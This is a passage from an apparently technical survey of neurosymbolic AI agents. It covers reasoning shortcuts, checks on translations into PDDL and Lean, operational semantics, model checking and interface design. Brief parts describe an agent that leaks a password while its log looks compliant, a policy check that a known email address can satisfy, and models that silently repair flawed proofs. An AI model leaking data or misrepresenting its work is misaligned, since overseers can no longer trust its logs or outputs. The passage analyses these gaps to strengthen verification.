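Another approach, which needs no extra labels, adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the image from the concepts, as in Latplan. In the example with two sums, one shortcut reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 5 and 4. The sums are correct, but 2 and 5 are both read as 4, so the decoder cannot reconstruct both digits from that concept. The reconstruction penalty therefore excludes this mapping.

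Reconstruction does not exclude a mapping that gives each digit its own wrong name. Reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 also produces both sums, and the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4. Reconstruction would help against a `red_light` concept that covers both hazards, but for the same reason it would not help if the two names were swapped. The decoder also makes the system larger and harder to train. To reconstruct a street scene, someone may first have to outline the pedestrians and other objects.

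Processing objects separately can help too. Suppose a system reads two bits, each 0 or 1, and reports whether they differ. A network that reads both at once has 15 possible shortcuts. If the same network must read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1. In a street scene, this method needs another program to locate the objects, which can introduce errors.

If the network has only swapped the names of its concepts, engineers may be able to rename them after training, though they would need some labelled examples. Renaming cannot work if the network has merged two concepts into one.

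### Using disagreement as a warning

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, engineers can still identify which concepts to distrust. The bears method trains several extractors to predict the labels accurately while encouraging them to use different concepts. One might label pedestrians as red lights, and another might do the reverse. Their averaged predictions then have high uncertainty for both concepts but low uncertainty for `green_light`, because every extractor has to identify green lights correctly.

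Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 extractors were enough in experiments. Training them takes more computation than training one. The method identifies doubtful concepts, which shows where new concept labels would be most useful, but it doesn't correct them. Agreement among the extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

The agent also has to represent uncertainty correctly. Suppose half the extractors report only a pedestrian and the other half report only a red light, so every output means the car should stop. If the program stores two probabilities of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it will calculate a 25% chance that neither hazard is present, and so a 25% chance that the car may go. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single network that can represent dependencies between symbols, and in experiments it matched or improved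 on bears.

### Systems built on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data before it is adapted to a particular task. It might avoid many shortcuts because it has already learned to tell pedestrians from traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues expect training on huge numbers of captioned images to act partly like concept labels and partly like extra tasks. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tests a design that could benefit from this training. The design combines an object detector and a vision-language model with a compiled set of symbolic rules.

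If the engineers leave the foundation model unchanged, it cannot learn a shortcut from their labels. It can still misidentify things, and Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which such models failed on basic visual concepts. If the engineers train the model further on labels alone, the labels again do not determine which concepts it learns, although the model has a better starting point.

The measurements so far are limited. Bortolotti and colleagues included systems built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On the driving task, the label score was 0.90 and the concept score was 0.43. Under the emergency rules, the label score fell to 0.81, the smallest drop of any system tested. These systems have no explicit concepts, so the experimenters had to infer them from the network's activations, which adds noise to the concept score. CLIP is also much older than current models.

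When language models write the rules themselves, the concepts and the rules can also both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti and others have studied these joint shortcuts in systems that learn their rules from data. Joint shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones, and labelling the concepts does not guarantee that the system learns the right rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a related 2025 finding by Stein and others, who prompted language models to propose concepts and write programs that used them. Some of the programs were highly accurate even though their concepts did not correspond to the things they named. The existing theory does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed set of rules and an extractor trained to fit them.

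## Do language models solve the problem by translating into logic and code?

Language models now translate ordinary sentences into logic and code well enough that many designers build hybrid agents around this. In these agents, the model turns a request into a formal problem, a conventional program solves it, and the model puts the solution back into words. People can check the first step more easily than anything inside a network, because they can read both the sentence and the formula. But a formula can be well formed and solvable and still mean something different from the sentence.

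*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that answers Danish citizens' questions about contact with someone who has Covid-19. A language model handles the conversation, and a separate program determines the answer by applying the official guideline to the facts of the case.

### One request, three steps

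*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with requests like the following. A robot arm has three blocks in front of it, with b2 on b3 and b1 alone on the table, and the user asks it to reverse the order of the blocks in each tower.

The language model first writes the problem in PDDL, the standard language for planning programs. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. The goal here could be:

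`(and (on b3 b2) (on-table b2) (on-table b1))`

A planner then finds a plan with four steps: lift b2 off b3, put it on the table, pick up b3 and stack it on b2. Finally, the language model describes the plan to the user.

Now suppose the model takes "ends up on top" to mean only that nothing is on top of b3. It writes `(and (clear b3) (arm-empty))` as the goal. The planner lifts b2 off b3, puts it on the table and stops. Both steps are legal and the plan achieves the written goal, but the user gets three separate blocks. The model might report that b3 has nothing above it, which is true and could sound like success. Limiting the model to a fixed list of allowed symbols wouldn't prevent this mistake, because `clear` is a valid symbol in this domain.

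A translation can therefore fail in three places, and each needs its own test.

| Goal the model writes | Does it parse? | Can a planner solve it? | Does it mean what the user said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(and (on b3 b2)` | no, a bracket is missing | – | – |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on b2 b3))` | yes | no | no |
| `(and (clear b3) (arm-empty))` | yes | yes | no |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on-table b2) (on-table b1))` | yes | yes | yes |

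Software can run the first two tests on any PDDL problem. The third needs some independent record of what the user meant.

### From Planetarium to current models

Planetarium supplies that record by pairing each of its 145,918 descriptions with a correct PDDL problem. Comparing a model's answer with the correct one still takes some work. The goal `(and (on b3 b2) (clear b3) (clear b1) (arm-empty))` is also right for the request above, although it shares only one fact with the goal in the last row. If b3 is on b2, nothing is on b1 or b3, and the arm is empty, then b1 and b2 must be on the table.

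Zuo and colleagues handle this by adding to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. Both goals above then grow to the same six facts. The program turns each problem into a graph that links objects to the facts about them, then checks whether the objects can be paired so that the two graphs match, so the names of the blocks don't matter. When a request leaves the choice of blocks open, as in "make a tower of height 3", the program accepts any choice. They prove that their method gives the right verdict under their definition of equivalence. But they had to write an efficient way to add these facts for each kind of problem separately, and did so for only three.

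In 2024, 94.4% of the planning problems that GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Some errors had little to do with understanding the request. For example, models often assigned types to objects even though the planning domain they were given had none.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on samples of 60 Planetarium problems. Their system gave each model up to three attempts and told it what had gone wrong after each one. The table also shows how often the result contained exactly the same facts as the reference, ignoring object names.

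| Model | Solvable | Matches the reference fact for fact | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 81% | 93% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 77% | 100% |

With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-5.5 reached 98%, so the gap that Planetarium exposed has nearly closed on Planetarium's own problems. However, the samples are small, and even a perfect score on 60 problems is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The descriptions are also close to PDDL in form, while real users leave things out. A literal comparison would have failed almost a quarter of Opus 4.7's correct translations (middle column), which makes it a poor test.

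The results are harder to interpret for PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations to the language. The system accepted 93% to 100% of the problems that the two stronger models wrote, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference fact for fact. Rosa and colleagues had no test for whether these problems meant the same thing as the reference, so we don't know how many of those that didn't match were wrong.

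Results on logic programs are also good. Gasparro and Ciancarini, in *Operability as Structural Grounding*, had language models write logic programs for scheduling jobs. In one comparison, accuracy was 13% when the model worked out the program's result itself and 97% when a solver ran the program. On mazes, running the model's code raised accuracy from 56% to 100%. Writing in a formal language without running it was less accurate than reasoning in ordinary words. These figures measure correct final answers rather than correct translations, but a wrong translation would usually lead to a wrong schedule, so most of the translations were probably right.

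### What a proof checker secures

A planner shows that one plan works, while a proof can cover every possible case. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last.

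One of these theorems might state that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. An ordinary test would try only some of those inputs. But a library that never crashed and unpacked every file into the wrong text would also satisfy the theorem. The checker verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone else has to check that the statement expresses what users need. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how the software should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong.

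Mathematicians face the same difficulty with Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks proofs. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 197 cases from 18 Lean projects in which a formal statement might not match its source. One is a theorem in statistics that we can restate in terms of a fair game. In the source, the result of each round becomes known only after the round, but an early Lean version required it to be known beforehand. The expected result of the next round in a fair game is zero, and a result that is already known equals its expected value. The Lean version therefore covered only games in which nobody ever wins or loses anything, so even a correct proof of it would be useless.

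Such mismatches are common when models write the statements. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning, as judged by two language models. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning.

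For a single important theorem, people can do the check themselves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Experts needed to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. Qiu and colleagues report that, in a project on Brownian motion, a tool picked out 14 of the 227 items behind the main theorem as the ones that matter for its meaning. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in separate files, so that software can confirm that each proof is for the agreed statement and experts can sign off on the statements.

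Having the intended behavior in writing helps a great deal. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in which software broke an unwritten rule about how it should behave. One method was to attempt an informal proof that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found 8 of the bugs when the model had to infer the rule, and all 21 when researchers supplied it. Part of the difference is due to a hint, since researchers supplied the specific rule that the bug broke. Models are also getting better at inferring such rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

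### Checking meaning automatically

The best check is to compare a translation with a formal version that people already trust, as Planetarium does with its reference problems.

This comparison is easy only when the two versions are nearly identical. Otherwise a program has to decide whether they are equivalent, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every pair of formulas in ordinary first-order logic. Logical equivalence is also too lenient for theorems. Once two statements have been proved, each follows trivially from the other, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. A useful test must therefore also compare how the statements are built, as *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) proposes. The test's designer then has to decide how much structural difference to allow, just as the designer of a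 semantic encoding has to decide which encoding functions to allow.

Most requests have no trusted formal version, because the model is being used to write one. Engineers therefore have to use indirect checks, and the blocks example shows which errors each check can catch.

One check is back-translation, in which a model turns the formula back into words so the user can compare them with the request. If it renders `(clear b3)` as "nothing is on b3", the user may notice the mismatch. But a model that misread the request may make the same mistake in reverse and write "b3 is on top". In Lean, it may also rely on a definition's name without checking what the definition requires.

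Test cases avoid this because they use concrete situations. The engineer could describe all three blocks lying separately on the table and ask the user whether the job is done. The user would say no, even though this arrangement satisfies the faulty goal. A few well-chosen situations can reveal many errors, but they can't cover every way two formulas might differ.

Engineers can also ask for several independent translations and use a solver to check them for differences. If four translations require b3 to be on b2 and one requires only that b3 be clear, the request needs rechecking. As with the bears method, agreement is less informative than disagreement, because all the translators may have misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

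Finally, a language model can judge whether a translation is faithful. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 verdicts from GPT-4.1 mini and agreed with 13. The model had rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three unfaithful ones. Newer models do much better. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol judged 82.7% of the 197 cases correctly, although always answering "mismatch" would have scored 56%. That is accurate enough to help a human reviewer find errors, but not to replace one when an error would have serious consequences.

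Repairing a translation until it runs can make it less faithful to the original. On one set of planning problems, the repair process used by Rosa and colleagues raised the share of GPT-4.1 mini's translations that passed every automatic check from 40% to 42%, but lowered the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. The same conflict arises when a model translates a flawed proof into Lean. A faithful translation would keep the mistake, so Lean should reject it, but a model optimized to produce code that Lean accepts may fix the mistake without saying so. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) suggests that rewarding models for preserving gaps and errors may make their translations more faithful.

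### How much of the problem goes away

There is a good case that this design removes most of the translation problem. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that code is the right medium between a model and its task because other programs can run it, people can inspect it, and it records progress from one step to the next. An engineer no longer has to find out which activations represent "b3 is on b2", because the model writes the fact down and the planner uses exactly what it wrote. A checker can also stop the model's mistakes from affecting later steps. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

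When both languages are formal, software can define and check correctness without human judgement. Theorem's *lf-lean* project translated 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq, a proof checker, into Lean, another proof checker. Its software generated a correctness condition for each translation, and AI models on their own produced translations with proofs of correctness for 97% of the statements. Turning a person's intention into a formal statement in the first place remains difficult, as it always has been for human programmers.

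But this translation differs from the one in the earlier sections. A sentence is already symbolic, so turning it into PDDL replaces one set of symbols with another. The language model does this through its activations, which remain as hard to interpret as before. Fu and colleagues themselves write that "model-internal latent reasoning" is not code.

Translating rules into logic or code also leaves grounding unaffected. Suppose a language model reads a driving manual and writes the car's stopping rule as a line of Python. The line runs and matches the manual, but it does not determine which camera images make `pedestrian` true. If the vision network has learned a reasoning shortcut, the new code will rely on it just as the old rule did.

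How much this matters depends on which part of the agent chooses its actions. In the blocks example, the planner acts only on the written goal, so anyone who reads the goal knows what the arm will try to achieve. The model's activations can affect the outcome only through what the model writes, which people can compare with the request. The same is true of the Danish chatbot, as long as the model also reports the program's answer correctly.

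In many agents, the language model instead chooses each action itself and writes plans or code along the way. Such an agent's files might contain the line `goal = "reach the station"`, but nothing forces the model's next action to depend on it. The line may correctly translate the user's request and still misdescribe the goal guiding the network's actions. The same doubt applies to any reasoning the model writes about itself. None of the tests in this section would detect such a mismatch, because they all compare one piece of text or code with another.

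## What does a formal account of the agent's execution steps settle?

The parts of an agent can work together badly even if each translation is correct. The car's reasoner might act on a belief that the camera code has deleted, or carry out the same command twice. An operational semantics, the set of formal rules for an agent's steps, removes this kind of ambiguity about how the parts interact. It can describe every exchange between them exactly, but it does not show whether the exchanged beliefs are true.

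### Reading one rule aloud

An operational semantics treats a running system as a list of parts, each in some state. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes the usual format for a rule, with the conditions above a line and the conclusion below it. Here is a slightly simplified example:

```
        A  →  A′   (A adds the belief b)
-------------------------------------------
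    ⟨A, R, Σ⟩  →  ⟨A′, R, Σ ∪ {b}⟩
```

A is the program that turns sensor data into beliefs, and A′ is the same program after it takes a step. R is the reasoner, and Σ is the set of beliefs that A and R share. Under the rule, if A can take a step that adds the belief b, then the whole system can take a step in which A becomes A′, b is added to Σ, and R stays the same.

In the car, A is the code that compares the vision network's output with 0.5, and b might be `pedestrian`. This rule adds the belief to the shared set Σ in a single step. The reasoner R keeps working from what it read earlier until the system applies another rule, which lets R read Σ.

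### An abstraction engine for a satellite

*Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) describes a BDI agent that helps control a satellite that has to stay above a fixed point on the equator. An ordinary feedback controller can correct small drifts by adjusting power and direction, but if a fuel line ruptures, the agent has to decide whether to switch to another line or another thruster. The designers had to connect streams of numbers to named beliefs, as they would in a neural-symbolic agent, although the satellite has no neural network.

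They put a program called an abstraction engine between the controller and the reasoner. The state of the whole system is a list of eight items:

| Symbol | Part | Its role in the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Physical engine | Runs the feedback controller and sets the valves and thrusters |
| Ω | Continuous engine | Makes calculations, such as a path back to the right position |
| A | Abstraction engine | Translates between numbers and symbols |
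| R | Reasoning engine | Makes the decisions, as a BDI program |
| Δ | Sensor data | Holds readings that A has not yet processed |
| Σ | Shared beliefs | Holds beliefs such as `broken(x)` |
| Γ | Commands | Holds actions that R has requested |
| Q | Queries | Holds calculations that R has requested |

Sixteen rules describe the steps this system can take. None of them lets R read the sensor data directly, so all its information about the satellite has to come through A.

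The abstraction engine translates in both directions. Abstraction turns sensor data into shared beliefs, and reification turns a command from R into instructions for the hardware. Dennis and colleagues also use a function named fof, which rewrites raw data as a logical statement before abstraction begins. Suppose the fuel pressure drops in the first thruster on the satellite's x axis:

1. The physical engine sends the tag `xthruster1` with three numbers, for current, voltage and fuel pressure.
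2. The function fof rewrites this as `thruster(x, 1, C, V, P)`, where P is the pressure.
3. The abstraction engine finds that the pressure is below 1 and adds `broken(x)` to the shared beliefs.
4. The reasoner reads this belief and requests a change of fuel line. If the satellite were already using the second line, it would request a spare thruster instead.
5. The abstraction engine turns the request into valve settings. It then records that the second line is in use and deletes `broken(x)`.

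In the last step, the abstraction engine deletes `broken(x)` because it has sent the command, without measuring the pressure again. If the second line is also faulty, the shared beliefs will be wrong until the next reading arrives. The sixteen rules let the engine delete a shared belief whatever the state of the thruster.

The rules also make requesting a calculation and receiving its result separate steps, so the abstraction engine can process new sensor data while the continuous engine is still working out a path.

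### What three working systems changed

Dennis, Aitken and colleagues (2016), in *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines*, revised the rules after building three systems: a robot arm that sorts waste, a simulated convoy of cars, and a LEGO robot for teaching schoolchildren about agents. None of these systems had a continuous engine, so the researchers removed it from the description, along with the five rules for calculations and queries. An agent that needs a calculation can send the request to another program as an ordinary message and read the answer when it arrives.

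A single physical engine did not match the real systems either. The robot arm had separate programs for vision and movement, which also communicated with each other. The revised rules therefore define Π as a set of output channels and Δ as a set of input channels, and reduce the system state from eight items to six: ⟨Δ, Π, A, R, Σ, Γ⟩.

The arm also shows how an abstraction engine can restore information it hid from the reasoner. The vision program reports what each item is and where it lies. The abstraction engine passes only each item's kind to the reasoner, which decides, for example, to compost the plant matter. The engine then adds the location to the command before it goes to the arm. Someone who read only the reasoner's beliefs would know what the arm would pick up but not where it would reach.

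Dennis and colleagues stopped requiring sensor data in logical form because of their experience with the LEGO robot. Children wrote rules for how it should react to obstacles, and it sometimes reacted later than Bluetooth delays could explain. Its abstraction engine was itself a BDI agent, so to compare a distance with a threshold, it had to turn the reading into a logical statement and then use logical reasoning to find a matching plan. The researchers concluded that this process was more complex than the task required.

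In the next version of the robot, an ordinary Java class did the abstraction. Feedback from demonstrators and teachers suggested that removing the lag had improved the activity. The new version also used different robots, and tablets instead of laptops, so the feedback does not isolate the effect of the Java class. No one could have predicted the lag from the formal rules, because they specify the order of the steps but not how long each one takes.

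### Turning right, step by step

The 2016 paper illustrates the revised rules with fragments of a LEGO robot example, which we can join into one sequence. Suppose an object is 50 centimetres ahead of the robot, the abstraction engine counts anything closer than 60 centimetres as an obstacle (a threshold invented for this example), and a child has written the rule "turn right if there is an obstacle".

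| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the distance channel | The channel is empty and A holds `distance(50)` |
| 2 | A compares 50 with its threshold | Σ contains `obstacle` |
| 3 | R reads the shared beliefs | The child's rule applies |
| 4 | R requests a turn | Γ contains `turn_right` |
| 5 | A takes the request | Γ is empty and A holds `do(turn_right)` |
| 6 | A expands the request | A holds `right.back()` and `left.forward()` |
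| 7 | A sends one wheel command | The motor channel contains `right.back()` and A still holds `left.forward()` |
| 8 | A sends the other wheel command | A has no commands left to send |

The rules settle several questions that a diagram of boxes and arrows would leave open. For example, if R requests the same turn twice before A responds, the robot turns only once, because Γ is a set and can't hold two copies of `turn_right`. A designer who wants two turns has to make R wait or give each request its own number. The rules also settle what can change a belief. Only A and R can delete `obstacle`, so it remains in Σ even if the distance sensor stops working.

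After step 7, the robot has received an instruction for only one wheel, and the system may take some other step before it sends the second. The 2010 rules treated all the instructions from one command as a single step, so they left out this intermediate state, although a real robot would still pass through it. The state hardly matters for a toy, but it could endanger a satellite that has closed one fuel valve and not yet opened the other. With the revised rules, an engineer can ask what else might happen at that moment.

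### Checking every decision the reasoner can make

Exact rules also let a computer check the reasoner. Model checking explores every sequence of steps a system could take and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) apply it to the reasoner alone in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be bad, but they do not try to prove that nothing bad will ever happen in the world.

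The reasoner's only inputs are shared beliefs and messages from other agents. An engineer can list the possible beliefs by reading the abstraction engine's code, and the possible messages by reading the other agents' code. The checker, AJPF, then runs the reasoner's program under every combination of the listed inputs. To limit the work, Dennis and colleagues let the inputs change only when the reasoner acts. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), one benefit is that AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run. The check happens before the agent is in use, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

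Model checking found faults that ordinary testing had missed. Dennis and colleagues had already tested a program for satellites flying in formation, both in simulation and on physical hardware. Their tests included a "gremlin" program that introduced hardware failures. Model checking showed that the satellites needed extra plans to handle rapidly changing information. In one case, a satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received information that a thruster had broken. In another, a thruster reported a fault again just after the satellite had fixed it.

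Checking takes much longer as the number of inputs grows. When no thruster could fail, the checker explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When all three could fail, it explored 16,609 states in an hour and 19 minutes, and it proved only a weaker property, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. To prove that the satellite would recover and hold its position, Dennis and colleagues had to limit the failures to one thruster. They ran these tests on an old laptop. A faster computer would shorten the runs, but the number of combinations would still multiply as inputs were added.

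Their search-and-rescue example shows how a proof about beliefs can support a conclusion about the world. A robot looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
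- The robot believes it is in a particular square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

Two of these assumptions state that the robot's sensor data lead to correct beliefs. The method makes them explicit, so engineers can test them separately, but the proof gives no evidence for them.

Other mathematics can sometimes supply that evidence. In another example, the checker proved that a car with adaptive cruise control accelerates only when it believes `safe`. Sarah Loos and others had already produced a formula that calculates the safe distance from the cars' positions, speeds, braking limits and reaction time, and had proved that keeping this distance prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues could therefore assume that another program calculated `safe` correctly and check only how the reasoner used it, but no comparable formula exists for `pedestrian`.

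### A wrong belief can obey every rule

If a programmer reversed the comparison in the LEGO robot, so that it added `obstacle` when the way was clear, each exchange would still follow the rules, and every property proved about the reasoner alone would still hold. But the robot would turn right in open space and drive into walls. The 2010 paper assumes that abstraction is a function from sensor data to shared beliefs, but does not require those beliefs to be true.

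The satellite code printed in that paper stores the fuel pressure in a variable named `P`, but its test for a broken thruster compares 1 with `P1`, which none of those lines sets. This is probably a slip in the printed version, but it shows how easily an error could enter. The sixteen rules do not reveal it, because they describe how the engine adds `broken(x)` and not when it should.

An engineer can find a wrong variable or a reversed comparison by reading the code. But if the abstraction engine contains a trained network, the code shows only the threshold on the network's output, not what makes that output rise, so a reasoning shortcut could go unnoticed.

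One response is to include perception errors in the verification. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) discusses earlier work that models a perception system as a confusion matrix, a table of how often each real situation produces each belief. For example, suppose the car's network detects 98% of pedestrians in labelled test images, and a model checker has proved the car always stops when it believes `pedestrian`. An engineer could then estimate that the car would stop for at least 98% of pedestrians in similar images. How well this estimate applies to real streets depends on how closely the test images resemble them. The paper warns that a matrix fitted to data may be too optimistic, which could let an unsafe system pass verification. It proposes a perception model that provably accounts for this uncertainty.

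### The same approach with language models

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use five rules to describe a language model that works with tools:

1. *Infer:* the language model receives the text so far and produces an output.
2. *Invoke:* the surrounding program finds a tool call in the output and adds it to the text.
3. *Execute:* the program runs the tool.
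4. *Feedback:* the program adds the tool's result to the text, and the cycle starts again.
5. *Terminate:* if the output contains no tool call, it becomes the final answer.

The Agent-C system changes the *Infer* step so that a solver checks each proposed tool call against the history of earlier calls. If a call would break a written policy, the language model has to try again. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, this raised policy compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

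This is a strong guarantee about the order of events, because the surrounding program controls every tool call. But it depends on how the policy defines an event. In one example, the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. The formal version requires only that the agent has already looked up an account by email address and that the account matches the order. Someone who knew another customer's email address could meet that condition. The solver would correctly approve the call, and the agent would give the order details to the wrong person.

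Other work proves general properties of the program around the language model. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) gives rules for agent configurations, with 42 theorems checked in Coq. One theorem is that an agent limited to 20 rounds will stop within 20 rounds, provided each call to a language model or tool returns. Liu also built a tool that finds faults such as a missing stop action, and reports that 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub were incomplete. That figure probably overstates the problem. Only 54% of the tool's warnings were right when it read the configuration files alone, because many agents define the missing behaviour in separate Python code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further by proving properties of the actual program that calls the language model.

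These proofs cover any language model because they make almost no assumptions about it. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, states this idea in a compact form. An "agentic machine" has three components, (S, p, h):

- S is the set of states the surrounding program can be in.
- p is a function that turns a state into a prompt.
- h is a function that takes a state and the language model's reply and gives the next state, unless the program stops or runs forever.

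The language model can be any function from prompts to replies, so a theorem about the machine remains true when engineers replace the language model with a newer one. The theorem would also remain true if they replaced it with a generator of random text, so it can't show that the language model understands the prompt or that its reply is true.

How much the rules guarantee also depends on how tightly h limits the next state. O'Connor describes a design in which the surrounding program runs the language model's reply as code, which determines what happens next. O'Connor proves that for each of the machine's other states, some reply leads there from the starting state. The rules still describe every step exactly, but they don't rule out any of those states. GPT-5.4 still solved 40 of 80 programming tasks with this design, compared with 43 with OpenAI's Codex program.

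### When the record of events is in doubt

Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software* that engineers should specify and check agents in much the same way as other programs. They also identify places where the older methods do not carry over, such as when a language model decides whether a basic statement is true. A program that tests whether fuel pressure is below 1 always gets the same answer for the same number. A driving agent might instead ask a language model whether an intersection is busy. The right answer depends on the time of day and on whether the car is in a city or a small town, and the model can also be wrong. A checker could then enforce "yield at a busy intersection" perfectly and still let the car go when it should yield.

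Another difficulty is that engineers can summarise one run of an agent in several ways. Suppose an agent acquires a file and has a sub-agent edit it, under the rule that no agent may acquire the file again until one has released it. The summaries could differ on when the main agent released the file.

| Order | If it released the file at the handover | If it released the file after the editing |
|---|---|---|
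| 1 | Main agent acquires | Main agent acquires |
| 2 | Main agent releases | Sub-agent acquires |
| 3 | Sub-agent acquires | Sub-agent releases |
| 4 | Sub-agent releases | Main agent releases |
| Verdict | Obeys the rule | Breaks the rule |

Both logs can describe the same run. This ambiguity does not arise for the LEGO robot's shared beliefs, because the rules define each addition or deletion as a step and record which part of the system made it. With the sub-agent, someone has to decide what counts as a release. Barke and Murali conclude that engineers need to define carefully how they turn a run into a log, and to treat that procedure as a formal object in its own right. The same issue arose with the four-unit network, where the correctness of the translation depended on which moments were compared.

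A log can also omit the most important event. Barke and Murali imagine an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. If the log has entries only for reading and sending email, the agent appears to have followed its rules. They suggest allowing only listed actions, which would forbid the leak even if nobody had written a rule about passwords. This can work when every action must pass through a program that can refuse it. The language model's internal computation does not pass through such a program, so a list of permitted actions cannot show what goals or beliefs led the agent to choose its actions.

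## How should the interface between the two parts be designed?

Formal rules can specify when information passes between an agent's neural and symbolic parts, but the designer still has to decide where the parts meet, which symbols can pass between them, how to express uncertainty, and whether the symbolic part can correct the neural part. Experiments support some of these choices, while others rest mainly on argument.

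### Where the parts meet

Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, sort hybrid systems by how their parts connect. Their nine codes run from I0, where a network simply calls outside tools, to I8, where people review and revise the system using logs and explicit rules. An engineer could use any of these four patterns to give the car its stopping rule:

| Code | How the car uses the rule | What an inspector can read while it drives |
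|---|---|---|
| I1 | The network outputs `pedestrian` and `red_light`, and the rule turns them into a decision | Both beliefs and the rule |
| I2 | The rule adds a penalty during training, and afterwards the network drives alone | Only the network's decision |
| I4 | The network chooses an action, and a filter blocks it if it breaks the rule | The actions the filter blocked, and why |
| I6 | A planner works out the route and asks the network whether each crossing is clear | The plan, the questions and the answers |

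The penalty in I2 only encourages the network to obey the rule, while the filter in I4 enforces it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls such a filter a shield. A shield can also work during training, to keep a robot from learning by dangerous trial and error. But if the network misses a pedestrian, any of I1, I4 and I6 could fail, because all three apply the rule to the network's reports.

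Mättas and colleagues applied their codes to 152 papers. A paper can count more than once if it has several goals or connects its parts in several ways, which gave 313 entries. They also labelled the support for each claim. "Measured" means an experiment, "formal" means a proof under stated assumptions, and "claimed" means that the paper only asserts it. The labels in their tables add up as follows:

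| Goal | Measured | Formal | Claimed | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 127 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Reliability | 54 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Understandability | 41 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Ethics and accountability | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Experiments support about nine in ten of the claims about performance but only half of the claims about understandability, which matter most to an inspector.

Training with rules (I2) accounts for 50 of the 127 measured performance results, more than any other pattern, partly because many researchers use it. The results come from different tasks, so they don't show that I2 would outperform I4 on the same task. The main risks of I2 are extra computation and mistakes in the rules, which training can pass on to the network. Formal verification (I5) gives stronger results but usually covers only one part of the system under particular assumptions. Mättas and colleagues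 noted this limit in 13 of the 17 reliability entries for I5.

An agent can also have several interfaces. *A Framework for Integrating Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Representations* (Clark, Hengst and colleagues) describes a robot that builds towers of blocks while people interfere. Its software is a hierarchy of components, one of which uses a physics simulator to supply spatial knowledge. Each component keeps its own beliefs, so an inspector would have to read several sets and check whether they agree.

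### Which symbols can cross

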